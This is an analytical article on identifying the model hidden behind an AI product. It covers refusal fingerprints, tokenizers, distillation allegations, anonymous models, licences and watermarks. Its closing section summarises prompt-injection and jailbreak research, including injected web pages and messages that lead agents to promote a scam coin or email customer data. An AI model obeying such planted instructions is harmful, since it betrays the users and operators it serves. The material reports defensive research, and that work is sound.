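Xu and Sheng propose what they call black-box verification for models whose weights are private. The model's owner would compute the vector privately, shorten it to a string of bits and publish the string with a zero-knowledge proof that it came from the real weights. Alternatively, a trusted third party would hold the vectors and compare them in a dispute. Neither scheme would let a tester compute the vector by asking the model questions. Xu and Sheng describe both schemes as theoretical and did not test the proofs.

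When compared using the short strings, which lose information, the pruned Llama scored between 0.08 and 0.16 against its relatives, while the unrelated Granite and Llama 2 scored 0.125 with each other. Comparing public strings could therefore miss a heavily altered copy that comparing the full vectors would catch.

Two older methods that also use weights or activations, HuRef and REEF, matched refusal vectors' 100% accuracy on a set of 48 models. Two methods that need only questions and answers scored 52.1% and 58.3%, but both work only if the owner planted secret question-and-answer pairs in the model before release. The most likely users of refusal vectors are a developer checking a suspicious download and a regulator with the power to demand weights.

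### Do imitators inherit refusals?

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) says that models other companies train on Claude's answers are unlikely to retain Anthropic's safeguards. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says without qualification that the safeguards "do not transfer". Neither document gives a test result.

The claim is obviously right for Anthropic's classifiers, because they are separate software and training on Claude's text would not reproduce them. But the refusals Claude writes itself are ordinary text, so a model trained on enough of them will probably learn to produce them. Grok's reference to OpenAI's policy suggests that a model can even pick up another company's name by accident.

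How much an imitator inherits should depend on what its developer collected. According to Anthropic, the campaigns it detected mainly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, where Claude seldom has reason to refuse. Developers also have an incentive to avoid or discard refusals, since a refused question is wasted effort. Anthropic reports that staff at Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Claude Fable 5, gave up because of its safeguards, and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. A model trained on data gathered this way would learn how Claude solves problems but very little about what Claude refuses.

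In February, Anthropic also alleged that DeepSeek's accounts had asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, on subjects such as dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic inferred that DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from these subjects. If so, DeepSeek's deflections on Chinese politics may partly use Claude's wording while following a rule that Claude doesn't have. Testers who compare refusals should therefore score the wording separately from the choice of topics, since a model may use its teacher's wording to refuse topics its developer chose.

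Refusal rates don't consistently match the allegations either. Anthropic accuses both Moonshot and DeepSeek of training on Claude. But in RefusalBench, Kimi K2.6 refused nearly all the biology questions, much as the strictest Claude models did, while DeepSeek V3.2 refused almost none. Kimi may have learned to refuse from Claude, or Moonshot may have trained it to refuse for other reasons. Kimi's rate would also be high if Moonshot's servers had forwarded some of the questions to Claude. Running published Kimi weights on a separate machine rules out that last explanation for those weights, since no request reaches Moonshot's servers.

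A developer can imitate a vendor's model without contacting the vendor. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which resellers had recorded. It also alleges that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Because so much of Claude's text is in circulation, a Claude-like phrase in an unknown product is weak evidence that the product runs on Claude.

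### The accusations against Moonshot and DeepSeek

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies allegedly trained their models on Claude's answers, which would make those models imitators of Claude.

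The September report added that two of the companies had sent their own users' requests to Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot "silently forwarded" customer requests instead of processing them with Kimi. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests, mostly to Claude's Opus models, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot also allegedly saved some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training. If this is true, a tester who identified Kimi as Claude during those days could have been reading an answer Claude wrote, which would not show that the model Moonshot publishes is Claude.

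Whether users actually received Claude's answers depends on the company:

- For Moonshot, Anthropic says so directly. Its report states that Moonshot displayed Claude's responses to users who thought they were using Kimi.
- For DeepSeek, the heading says that the company "serves Claude instead of its own models", but the text beneath it describes only relayed requests and saved exchanges. It never states that DeepSeek showed users the results, though it calls the tactics similar to Moonshot's.
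- For Xiaomi, which allegedly replayed its users' conversations through Claude afterwards, Anthropic found no sign that users received Claude's answers.

Anthropic can see what reaches its servers and what it sends back, but it can't ordinarily see another company's chat window. Later messages in a relayed conversation could have shown what the user saw, since a user who replied to something only Claude had written must have seen it. The report doesn't say whether Anthropic has evidence of this kind or how else it knows what Moonshot displayed.

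It is also unclear how much of either service was affected. Three hundred thousand requests in ten days is about 30,000 a day, but Anthropic does not give Kimi's total traffic. Dellinger (2026), in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic’s Claims*, treats Anthropic's larger totals, 23 million for Moonshot and 12.1 million for DeepSeek, as counts of user inputs. Anthropic's report presents them as covering all distillation attributable to each company, which would include questions that the companies' own staff or software wrote.

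DeepSeek's alleged relay was selective, which would make it hard to catch. Anthropic says DeepSeek looked for requests from coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, tagged those users, and relayed some of those users' requests to Opus. Someone who tested DeepSeek through its chat page would have found nothing unusual. A better test would send the same questions, with the coding tool's system prompt in every case, through the chat page, through the coding tool, and to a local copy of DeepSeek's published weights. If only the coding tool's answers differed from the local copy's, and they resembled Claude's, relaying would be a good explanation.

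The evidence Anthropic cited in February for identifying Moonshot and DeepSeek was IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies, not the way their products refuse or write. The metadata on some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and other metadata led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. The "behavioral fingerprinting" Anthropic mentions looks for suspicious patterns in customers' requests and doesn't identify models. The September report relies on similar traces and on the content of relayed requests, such as internal code and working passwords from an engineer who believed Kimi was handling them.

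This is probably better evidence than any comparison of refusals, since imitation would explain a shared style but not a Kimi customer's conversation arriving at Anthropic. It is less certain when it depends on accounts alone. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through accounts it had linked to Alibaba, because several companies used the same resellers. Outsiders can't check any of this, since the logs belong to Anthropic. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and has used the February findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China.

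### The US advisory

On September 8, 2026, two days before Anthropic's report came out, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a similar accusation of imitation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026) identifies as AA26-251A. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

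The advisory lists which models each company allegedly copied, but gives no logs or measurements to support this, and some of the details are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 for later versions of V3, but not for the original R1 and not during the stated period.

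The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, had made the same accusation in July, about six weeks after Fable 5 became public. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence. Two months later, Anthropic wrote that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the related Mythos models. It describes attempts on Fable in the Zhipu case, and its account of Moonshot names only Opus. The agencies may have had other sources, but Anthropic's published findings don't confirm their claim about K3.

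The agencies allege in the advisory that MiniMax used hidden instructions to tell Claude Code it was a MiniMax product. Training data collected that way would contain Claude's habits without Claude's name, so the imitator would be less likely to reveal its origin when asked who made it. The agencies also advise American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A tester who sends a vendor thousands of near-identical questions to build a reference profile could be mistaken for a distiller and might unknowingly record altered answers.

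### What the companies and Beijing replied

Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September accusations, and DeepSeek did not answer an inquiry that Bloomberg sent outside office hours, according to 林. Neither fact is evidence for or against the accusations.

The Chinese government has responded mainly to the charge of imitation. After Kratsios spoke in July, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China opposed politicizing technology and trade, but he did not address whether Moonshot had copied Claude, according to 北京青年报's *白宫官员指责月之暗面复制Anthropic模型 外交部回应* (2026). A few days later, the commerce ministry said that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

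The ministry answered the advisory on September 9. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a normal and neutral technique, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. A longer Chinese text, 新华网's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), adds a complaint about the broad regional restrictions in some American companies' user agreements. The statement came out a day before Anthropic's report, so it can't be read as a denial that Moonshot or DeepSeek relayed users' requests.

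China's internet regulator apparently took the relaying more seriously. Dellinger, citing The Information, reported on September 22 that the Cyberspace Administration of China was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over the relaying and had questioned executives from several AI companies. The regulator was concerned that Chinese users' data had gone to a foreign company. An investigation doesn't confirm the accusation. But if the companies kept routing logs, the regulator can demand them and check which model answered each request.

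## Deciding how sure an identification is and what it can be used for

A regulator can demand routing logs, but most people who identify a model have only their test results and must decide how far to trust them. To do that, they need to know how often a positive result is right about an unknown product. Published accuracy measures only how often a method is right about models the researchers already knew.

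### How a 95% accurate test can be wrong half the time

Suppose 2,000 shops have chat assistants and 5% of the assistants run model A. A test for A is right 95% of the time, whether or not the assistant runs A.

| | Runs A | Runs another model |
|---|---|---|
| Test says A | 95 | 95 |
| Test says not A | 5 | 1,805 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 |

Half the positive results are wrong because the 1,900 other assistants produce as many false alarms as the 100 real ones produce hits. Negative results are much more reliable, as only 5 of the 1,810 are wrong.

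The calculation is shorter with odds. Before the test, the odds that an assistant runs A are 1 to 19. A positive result is 19 times as likely from an assistant that runs A as from one that doesn't (0.95/0.05), so the odds after the test are 19 to 19, or even.

A second test with the same accuracy would raise the odds of A to 19 to 1, a probability of 95%, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. Suppose the second test is another set of refusal questions, and 60% of the assistants that wrongly passed the first also wrongly pass the second, because the same strict system prompts cause both errors. A second positive result then multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and the probability of A rises from 50% to 61%.

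Token counts would help more than refusals, because a strict system prompt doesn't change how a model splits text. If every assistant built on model A matches A's tokenizer and 10% of other assistants do too, a match raises the probability that an assistant uses A from 50% to 91%.

Nobody publishes a census of hidden models, so the starting figure of 5% is usually a guess, and several values are worth trying. With the first test alone, a positive result is right 16% of the time if 1% of products run A, and 89% if 30% do.

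Base rates also matter when checking an advertised model. If 900 of 1,000 resellers are honest, a test with the 7.3% error rate from *One Token Is Enough* would reject about 66 of them along with about 93 of the 100 dishonest resellers, so roughly four in ten accusations would be false. Oakline should therefore repeat a failed test with fresh questions before complaining to its reseller.

### Anonymous models and what people guessed

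Outsiders rarely learn whether their identification of a product was right. Models released under code names are an exception. A vendor offers a new model on OpenRouter without saying who made it, users argue about its origin, and the vendor usually names it days or weeks later. These three appeared in 2026:

| Code name | Appeared | Main guesses | Real model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha | February 6 | GLM-5, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.2, a Claude model | Zhipu's GLM-5 |
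| Hunter Alpha | March 11 | DeepSeek V4 | Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro |
| Ox Alpha | August 20 | A GLM model, then Microsoft's MAI | Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash |

In *Identifying Pony Alpha*, the blogger davedean (2026) correctly identified the model three days before its official release. davedean sent Pony Alpha 17 short strings and compared its token counts with those from four public tokenizers. GLM-4's counts matched on 16 strings, Qwen2.5's on 11, and DeepSeek-V3's and Llama 3's on 10 each. Six strings had the same count under all four tokenizers, so they couldn't distinguish between them. GLM-4 matched on ten of the other 11 and was the only match on two: a 15-digit number and a control marker that GLM models use.

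The mismatch was in a row of three animal emoji, which took seven tokens on Pony Alpha and nine under GLM-4. davedean suggested that Zhipu had updated its tokenizer, and counted the mismatch as evidence of a newer model. That may be right, but nobody had predicted the mismatch, so it is better to treat it as unexplained than as supporting evidence. The blog post does report it, so readers can judge for themselves. The post also states its conclusions with decreasing confidence: the tokenizer was very similar to GLM-4's, the model was very likely from Zhipu, and it was likely GLM-5. The last conclusion depended on news that GLM-5 was due that month, because a tokenizer can't distinguish between versions that share it.

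Other people used weaker signs. According to *GLM-5*, an article on the release, the model called itself GLM under certain prompts and wrote in the style of the GLM series. Some people also noticed that 2026 is the Year of the Horse.

The popular guess about Hunter Alpha was wrong. In *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, Baptista (2026) collected the evidence that it was DeepSeek V4 just before its identity was revealed. The chatbot called itself a Chinese model and said its training data ended in May 2025, the same cutoff DeepSeek's chatbot gave. Its listing advertised a trillion parameters and a million-token context window, which matched press rumours about V4. One engineer considered its style of reasoning the strongest sign. Another tester, Umur Ozkul, thought it was probably not V4, citing differences from DeepSeek's existing models in architecture and token handling.

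On the same day, Xiaomi said that Hunter Alpha was an early test build of its own model, as The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4 is revealed to be from Xiaomi* reports. Most of the evidence for DeepSeek would have fitted any large new Chinese model, and the rumoured specifications may have been inaccurate. The similarity in reasoning style is harder to dismiss. Luo Fuli, a former DeepSeek researcher, runs Xiaomi's model team, and people who move between companies may take training methods with them, though nobody has shown that this explains the similarity.

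Ox Alpha is the most instructive case because token counts supported two different developers. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* reports that early evidence favoured Zhipu. The model's token counts and video processing matched those of Zhipu's GLM models, and some of its answers were nearly identical to theirs. Then people noticed that it seemed to use cl100k_base, a tokenizer published by OpenAI, and suspicion moved to Microsoft. According to the technology site tbreak, an analysis by the researcher Robert Lukoszko matched Ox Alpha to Microsoft's models and ruled out the leading Chinese companies.

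CTGT, a research firm, published its own analysis on August 24, two days before Zhipu (Z.ai) confirmed that the model was GLM. The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu* lists CTGT's evidence:

- Token counts for 11 test strings, including Thai, Korean, Arabic, emoji and single Chinese characters, all matched the GLM-5 series.
- The service accepted temperatures only up to exactly 1.0, which is Zhipu's documented limit.
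- Users couldn't switch off the model's reasoning, as with other GLM-5 reasoning models.
- A badly formed request produced the same unusual error message as on Zhipu's own service.

The way Zhipu built its tokenizer probably explains the error. Zhipu added Chinese and other multilingual tokens to cl100k_base to make the GLM-4 vocabulary, so English text and code should split almost identically under both. A tester who used mostly English strings could easily mistake a GLM model for a Microsoft one. CTGT mostly used strings in scripts where the two vocabularies should differ.

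The Microsoft theory also shows that "ruled out" is a stronger claim than "fits less well". A similar architecture is also weak evidence of who built a model, because companies copy published designs from each other. For example, Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* describes the model as combining attention components in the style of Kimi and DeepSeek with a scaled-down GLM design.

Refusals played a smaller part. In CTGT's tests, Ox Alpha answered questions about Xinjiang and Taiwan much as an American model would, but on Xi Jinping and the Chinese government's domestic legitimacy it was as restricted as DeepSeek V4 Flash. A tester who asked only about Xinjiang and Taiwan would have taken it for a Western model. Ox Alpha also refused a question about the dissident Liu Xiaobo, then answered it in full on a second try with the same settings.

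Three well-publicised cases are too few to calculate how often such guesses are right. The models in those cases were also easier to identify than the one behind Oakline's assistant would be, because OpenRouter gave testers token counts and settings, and no shop had restricted the topics. Some anonymous models come from companies that hardly anyone would list as candidates. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026), the listing page for the model of that name, mentions that another anonymous model, Union Alpha, was Pareto, from a company called Unbiased.

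### Three grades of conclusion

Readers can't tell much from "we identified the model", so a report should state one of a few defined grades. Three are probably enough:

| Grade | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with | The results fit the model, but also fit others that the tester hasn't excluded | Hunter Alpha as DeepSeek V4 |
| Probable | At least two kinds of evidence with different weaknesses agree, plausible rivals fit clearly worse, and the conclusion survives a realistic base rate | Ox Alpha as a GLM model, on CTGT's evidence |
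| Confirmed | Someone with direct knowledge names the model, or logs or weights show it, and no serious evidence conflicts | Kimi K2.5 as the base of Cursor's Composer 2 |

Each claim in an investigation gets its own grade. On August 24, the claim that Ox Alpha was a GLM model was probable, but the narrower claim that it was an unreleased version of GLM-5.3 was only consistent with the evidence, since the model might have belonged to the next generation.

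Some confirmations are stronger than others. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, so anyone with enough hardware could compare the published model with the anonymous service while the service was still running. When a company names its base model but releases no weights, outsiders have to rely on its statement, which is usually good enough if the company had no reason to invent the connection.

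The report should also contain what another person would need to repeat the test or find a mistake in it:

- the dates and times, with the country, account type and app version
- every question in its exact wording and language, the number of repeats, and whether each began a new chat
- the settings, if the tester could see or choose them
- every candidate and its version, the source of its reference answers, and the system prompts the tester tried on it
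- the full answers, the rule for counting refusals, and the cutoff the tester chose beforehand
- results that don't fit, including questions the tester tried and dropped

People tend to omit the last item. A tester who tries 40 questions and reports the eight that favour A can make almost any product look like A.

For Oakline, a good summary might read: "From November 3 to 5, the assistant's refusals and writing style were both closer to model A than to B or D under all four system prompts we tried. We did not measure C. Twelve slow answers about fumes look like they came from another model, and we can't fully explain them. The results are consistent with A." Although the refusals and style agree, "probable" would be too strong, because one hidden system prompt could distort both and nobody has excluded C.

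The evidence should be stronger when a mistake would do more harm. A curious customer can act on a result that is only "consistent with" a particular model, but a company that wants to accuse a supplier of fraud or breach of licence should have evidence beyond refusal tests.

### Licences that require a product to name its model

The licence for Kimi K2.5 requires some companies to name the model in their products. A comment in the forum discussion *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model* reproduces the clause. A company must "prominently display "Kimi K2.5"" in the user interface if its commercial product or service uses the model, or a derivative work of it, and has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

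The thresholds apply to the product, not the company, so a large firm could use Kimi in a small product without displaying the model's name. To prove a breach, Moonshot would have to show that the product uses K2.5 or a derivative, that it passes a threshold, that its interface doesn't display the name prominently, and that no separate agreement removes the duty. A fingerprint can help only with the first.

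In Cursor's case, even a confirmed identification wasn't enough to establish the possible licence breach that VentureBeat raised. Cursor had announced in November 2025 that its yearly revenue was running above $1 billion, or more than $80 million a month, but the terms of its partnership with Fireworks are private and may have replaced the public licence.

The clause also leaves unclear whether a model trained only on Kimi's answers counts as a derivative work. This is a legal question that can't be answered with a similarity score.

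Licences also change between versions. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a new clause about companies that run a "Model as a Service" business. If such a company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. The old revenue threshold was $20 million a month for one product, so the new one is far easier to reach, though it covers a narrower kind of business. GLM-5.3-Flash has an MIT licence, which requires anyone who passes on the software to include a copyright notice but doesn't require a product to display the model's name. A tester who has narrowed the model down only to "one of the Chinese open models" therefore can't tell which licence terms apply.

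### Harvey's disclosure, and rules about Chinese models

In August 2026 Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, launched a model called Tenet. Harvey said at launch that Tenet was a Kimi K3 base it had trained further with Fireworks for long legal tasks. Law firms could therefore ask about the base before using the model, and nobody had to intercept traffic or count refusals to identify it. Outsiders would have had difficulty doing so, because Tenet launched without public weights or an API.

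Like Cursor, Harvey had reasons not to disclose its base model. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* points out that OpenAI is an investor in Harvey and that Tenet uses Chinese weights for privileged client work. But disclosure seems to have become more common since Cursor's embarrassment in March. *OpenAI亲儿子反水，认中国模型做「赛博义父」* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 爱范儿, describes several Western models with known Chinese bases. Cosine, a British company, built Lumen Outpost on Kimi K2.6. The makers of the coding agent Devin have said publicly that its SWE-1.7 model uses Kimi K2.7, and Thomson Reuters also started from a Chinese open model.

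Some buyers are not allowed to use such products, or don't want to. In early 2025 Texas, New York and the Australian government barred DeepSeek from official devices. Rules like these name a company or an app, and they don't necessarily cover an American product built on Chinese weights. A buyer has to check whether the rule's definition of a Chinese model includes derivatives and models trained on Chinese models' outputs. 爱范儿 reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, trained its Inkling model from scratch but used text generated by Kimi K2.5 to begin the fine-tuning. Inkling contains none of Kimi's weights, so a rule about weights would allow it, but a rule about training data might not.

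The worry behind the rule also determines which evidence is useful. If the worry is that data will reach China, the buyer needs to know where the servers are and who runs them. Running Kimi's weights on an American host's machines doesn't send anything to Moonshot. A fingerprint can't show where a model runs, so the buyer should look at contracts and network records.

A buyer worried about political influence can test the product's answers directly, but normal answers don't prove that the product has no Chinese source. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports an experiment in which CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. In CTGT's own account, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, the new model started from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. CTGT compared matched questions, such as one about the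 Great Leap Forward and one about the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. DeepSeek's answers to the sensitive questions were about seven standard deviations from what CTGT expected, but the new model still behaved like its American base model. CTGT tested only one pair of models, so other training data might give a different result. The finding fits the earlier argument that a model trained to imitate another need not inherit its refusals.

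When a purchase must comply with such a rule, a written statement from the supplier is more useful than an outside test. It should name the base model and version, every substitute model, and any other model whose outputs were used in training. The buyer can then use a fingerprint to check the statement. If the supplier says its product runs an unmodified American model but the token counts match Kimi's, the buyer has a good reason to ask for logs.

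### What EU law requires companies to reveal

The EU's AI Act requires companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market to give documentation about it to firms that build it into their own systems. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and vendors of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026. Some open models are exempt.

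This duty would help Oakline, which builds on a vendor's model, but not Oakline's customers. A shop must tell people they are talking to an AI system unless that is obvious, but this part of the law doesn't require it to name the model.

A product maker that changes a model enough can become a vendor under the Act. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at roughly a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Cursor used about three times as much as the original training, according to VentureBeat's reading of Cursor's figures, which would put it far above the threshold. Whether Cursor would then owe its own documentation depends on how it supplies Composer 2 in the EU. Refusal tests can't measure how much computing power was used.

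Article 50(2) of the Act requires companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The duty began on August 2, 2026, with a transition period for systems already on the market. The mark doesn't have to identify the vendor, although a vendor's own mark may do so.

### Claude's watermark compared with a fingerprint

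Claude's mark does identify the vendor. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, all current Claude models and many older ones embed an invisible watermark in the text they write. This applies worldwide, and because the model itself adds the watermark, it is also present when a product reaches Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If Oakline's assistant ran on one of these models, its replies should carry the mark even if the system prompt told it to call itself Oakley.

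A tester's main difficulty is getting access to the text detector. It is in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, police, journalists, independent researchers and EU civil society organisations, and to some companies that must check their own output, but not to ordinary customers. One of the main advantages of a fingerprint is that it needs no permission from the vendor, so anyone who can ask questions and collect reference answers can try it.

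A watermark is a deliberate signal, so detecting one should be better evidence than a resemblance in style. But Anthropic warns that a detection shows only that Claude may have processed the text. For example, an employee could have used Claude to proofread a stock reply for a product that runs on another model. An investigator testing a chat assistant should therefore ask new questions, whose answers no employee could have prepared. A competitor's model trained on watermarked text might also reproduce traces of the watermark.

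A missing watermark is weak evidence that the model isn't Claude. Very short passages don't contain enough text for a reliable signal, and many customer service replies are short. Heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation can remove the watermark. For some older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the watermark may also be unreliable if the product maker changes the temperature or two related settings. Sun and colleagues found that style classifiers are less affected by rephrasing and translation.

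Files are easier to check because Anthropic attaches a Content Credential, a signed label in an open format called C2PA, when Claude creates a supported file such as a PNG or JPEG image. Anyone can read the label with a free checker. A valid signature is much harder to produce by accident than a Claude-like phrase. However, taking a screenshot or saving the file in another format can remove the label, and many chat products never create files.

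The two approaches work well together because they fail for different reasons. If a consumer group finds that Oakline's refusals resemble Claude's, and an eligible researcher then detects the watermark in a long, fresh answer, it is fair to grade the identification "probable". If the detector finds nothing, the group still can't exclude Claude, but it should examine other candidates more closely.

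### Ingredient lists and scam investigations

Software companies increasingly supply a bill of materials, a list of the components in a product, so that customers can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models. A useful entry for Oakline's assistant would give the model's exact version, its base model if it is a derivative, the host, the filters and any substitute models. An entry that named only Claude Fable 5.2 would be incomplete if flagged questions went to Opus 5.

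A list is still the supplier's own account, but testing can check parts of it. A buyer can check the claim "unmodified GPT-6 Sol" with a two-sample test. For the claim "based on Kimi K3", a buyer without the weights can check little beyond the tokenizer.

Police and banks can also use identification to investigate scams. If a scammer's chatbot runs on a commercial service, the vendor's logs could connect its messages to an account and a payment. White and colleagues' method of linking conversations can suggest which accounts belong together, and a fingerprint can suggest which vendor to ask first. "Consistent with" is good enough for these purposes, since a wrong guess only wastes an inquiry, but it isn't enough to tell the public that a particular company's model is behind the scam. Investigators can also apply to use Claude's watermark detector, though the mark may not survive translation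 or heavy editing. If the scammer runs an open model on a private machine, no vendor has logs, so even a correct identification won't lead to an account.

### Terms of service and other limits on testing

Testing a product can break its terms of use. OpenAI's terms have long forbidden users from reverse engineering its services or trying to discover their underlying components, and many other companies have similar terms. Sending an assistant ordinary questions and comparing the answers may not count as reverse engineering, but a company could argue that a systematic attempt to identify a hidden model does. The company would usually close the user's account, but it could also sue for breach of contract.

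A person testing Oakline's assistant is subject to Oakline's terms and, when collecting reference answers from model vendors, to those vendors' terms as well. Vendors commonly forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing models. A small program that recognises models hardly competes with Claude, but collecting the program's training data can look like distillation, so it is sensible to explain the project to the vendor first.

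Anonymous models come with further conditions. According to OpenRouter's listing, the provider of Ox Alpha kept users' prompts and the model's answers but didn't use them for training, and separate Stealth Model Terms governed all other use. Baptista reports that Hunter Alpha's notice allowed the provider to use the logged material to improve the model. A tester who sent probes to Hunter Alpha was therefore giving them to the company under investigation, which could have trained the next version to answer them differently.

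Reading an app's network traffic, as Fynn did with Cursor's, raises separate legal questions. EU law lets a lawful user of a program observe and test how it works while running it, and a contract can't remove that right. The right covers software on the user's own computer, but probably not a model on somebody else's server. It doesn't permit breaking into an account or reading other people's messages. The rules differ outside the EU, and a tester who plans to publish an accusation should get legal advice before collecting the evidence.

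## What attackers gain from knowing the model, and what providers can do

Terms of service restrain honest testers more than attackers, who can use the same methods and ignore the terms. An attacker might want Oakline's assistant to write something harmful under the shop's name, or to pass on a customer's order details. One common attack is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides an instruction in material the model will read, such as a product review, hoping the model will follow it. Product makers who keep the model's name secret do so partly to make such attacks harder.

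### Why a known model is easier to attack

Attackers who know the model can look up its known weaknesses. Pasquini and colleagues mention glitch tokens and privacy attacks that work only on certain model architectures. Other weaknesses are in the code a model has written. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) describes a lookup table based on a model's tendency to repeat its own programming mistakes. The table links features that any visitor can see to the hidden flaws that usually come with them. If a model wrote Oakline's website, an attacker who knew the model's family could use such a table to decide which flaws to look for first, without seeing the site's source code.

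The attacker can also practise elsewhere. Anyone can download an open model and study its internals, or buy access to a closed one from its vendor. Oakline may limit how many questions a visitor can ask, and it might notice a thousand strange ones, but it can't see what happens on another company's servers. Pasquini and colleagues add that vendors typically don't limit the number of prompts. This helps attackers less now than it did in 2024, because vendors such as OpenAI monitor accounts for risky requests, though nobody monitors an open model running on a private machine.

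Pasquini and colleagues simulated the whole sequence on their own computers. They set up HuggingChat, an open chat application that can search the web, with Phi-3-mini as its model. LLMmap identified the model from its answers to eight questions. They then used a separate copy of Phi-3-mini to prepare a hidden instruction, which they placed in a simulated web page. When the application retrieved the page, its answer promoted an invented cryptocurrency. The application had received only the eight questions and the final attack. But this was a single success against one small model, and they did not try a generic instruction on the same application, so it's hard to say how much identifying the model helped.

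Oakline's system prompt and filters could stop an attack that works on a copy of the bare model. But an attacker who has also identified the filters can practise against both the model and the filters.

An attacker may not need to identify the exact model. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, gave 10,329 jailbreak prompts to 20 open models and compared every pair. They measured similarity by checking whether both models represented the same harmless prompts as close together. When two models were very similar, a jailbreak working strongly on one was always a good predictor of success on the other, but results varied widely among dissimilar models. Training one model on another's harmless answers also made jailbreaks carry over better. An attacker who has identified only the model's family, or who has built a rough imitation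 without identifying anything, may therefore already have much of the benefit of knowing the exact model.

### How much does identification add?

Direct measurements are few, and they cover only the simplest use of a model's name. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, tested an AI agent for a fictitious bank. An injected message told the agent to email a customer's data to an attacker. With GPT-4o as the model, they varied how the message addressed the model and the customer:

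| Names in the message | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Neither name | 12.69% |
| Wrong model name | 11.1% |
| Right model name | 14.25% |
| Right customer name | 15.8% |
| Both names right | 16.79% |

The right model name added about 1.6 percentage points to the success rate, half as much as the customer's first name did, and a wrong model name did worse than none. These differences are tiny: the study's main test combined 16 tasks with four versions of the instruction, and if this test used the same 64 combinations, 1.6 points is about one extra success. In *AgentDojo* (2024), the benchmark the study built on, knowing both names raised the success rate by 1.9%, while picking the best of four wordings for each task raised it by 10%.

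An attacker who has identified a model gains little by addressing it by name, but may gain more by using an attack prepared for that model instead of a generic one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31 attempts, and some strategies worked across several model families. Attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same pattern in agents that browse the web. Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

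An attacker who doesn't know Oakline's model can therefore prepare against the toughest model available and have a fair chance. Identifying the model probably matters most when Oakline runs one of the tougher ones, because attacks prepared on a weaker model would seldom work. Knowing the model can also help an attacker choose targets, since success rates in the competition ranged from 0.5% for one model to 8.5% for another.

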